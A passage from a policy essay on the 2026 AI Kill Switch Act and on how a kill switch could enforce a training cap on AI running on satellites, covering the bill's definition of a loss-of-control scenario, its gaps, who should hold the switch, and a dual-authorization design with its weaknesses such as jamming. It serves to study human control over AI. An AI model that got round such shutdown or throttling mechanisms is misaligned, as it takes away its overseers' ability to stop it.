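A related bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is before Congress. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill also calls for incident reports and a graduated response. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's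 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress takes over.

Leicht says that a law passed after the satellites are launched would be useless if the government could not reach the systems running on them. The bill would at least make developers keep a working switch, but it is a poor tool for enforcing a training cap. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model taking a risky action its developer did not intend. Deliberately training a model above the cap would not fit that definition, because the company intends to do it. The company would also hold the switch and have little reason to use it. The bill would cover only companies that generate at least $500 million a year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels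 Capitol Hill Action*, 2026), so a new subsidiary might fall outside it.

### Who should hold the switch

Leicht himself raises the main objection, which is that remote control over a country's AI infrastructure would concentrate a great deal of power. He does not want officials to improvise such a system and hand it to an unconstrained executive. A president could use it to punish a company for its politics, or to cut off foreign customers in a trade dispute.

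The fear is reasonable, since governments use the powers they have. Lieu's office says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two of Anthropic's models over their hacking abilities. Lieu sees that as a reason to create a clear legal process, but a critic could equally see it as a warning about what officials would do with a power designed for shutting down models.

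For a training cap, though, the switch could be much weaker than the one Leicht has in mind. A device that could only slow data transfer between satellites would stop most large runs while leaving each satellite able to answer users' questions, so whoever controlled it could do less harm. It would not stop a dangerous model that fits on one satellite. A single very large satellite would need a limit on its internal connections instead.

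Members of a cap would also have to decide which government controls the switch. If only the state of registry can use it, it is useless when that state breaks the agreement. One solution is to let the processors work together at full speed only while they keep receiving fresh authorization, signed by both the state of registry and an international body. Either could then stop a run by declining to sign. But anyone who jammed the signal for long enough would also stop the run, and a government that relied on those satellites in a war would be reluctant to accept that risk.
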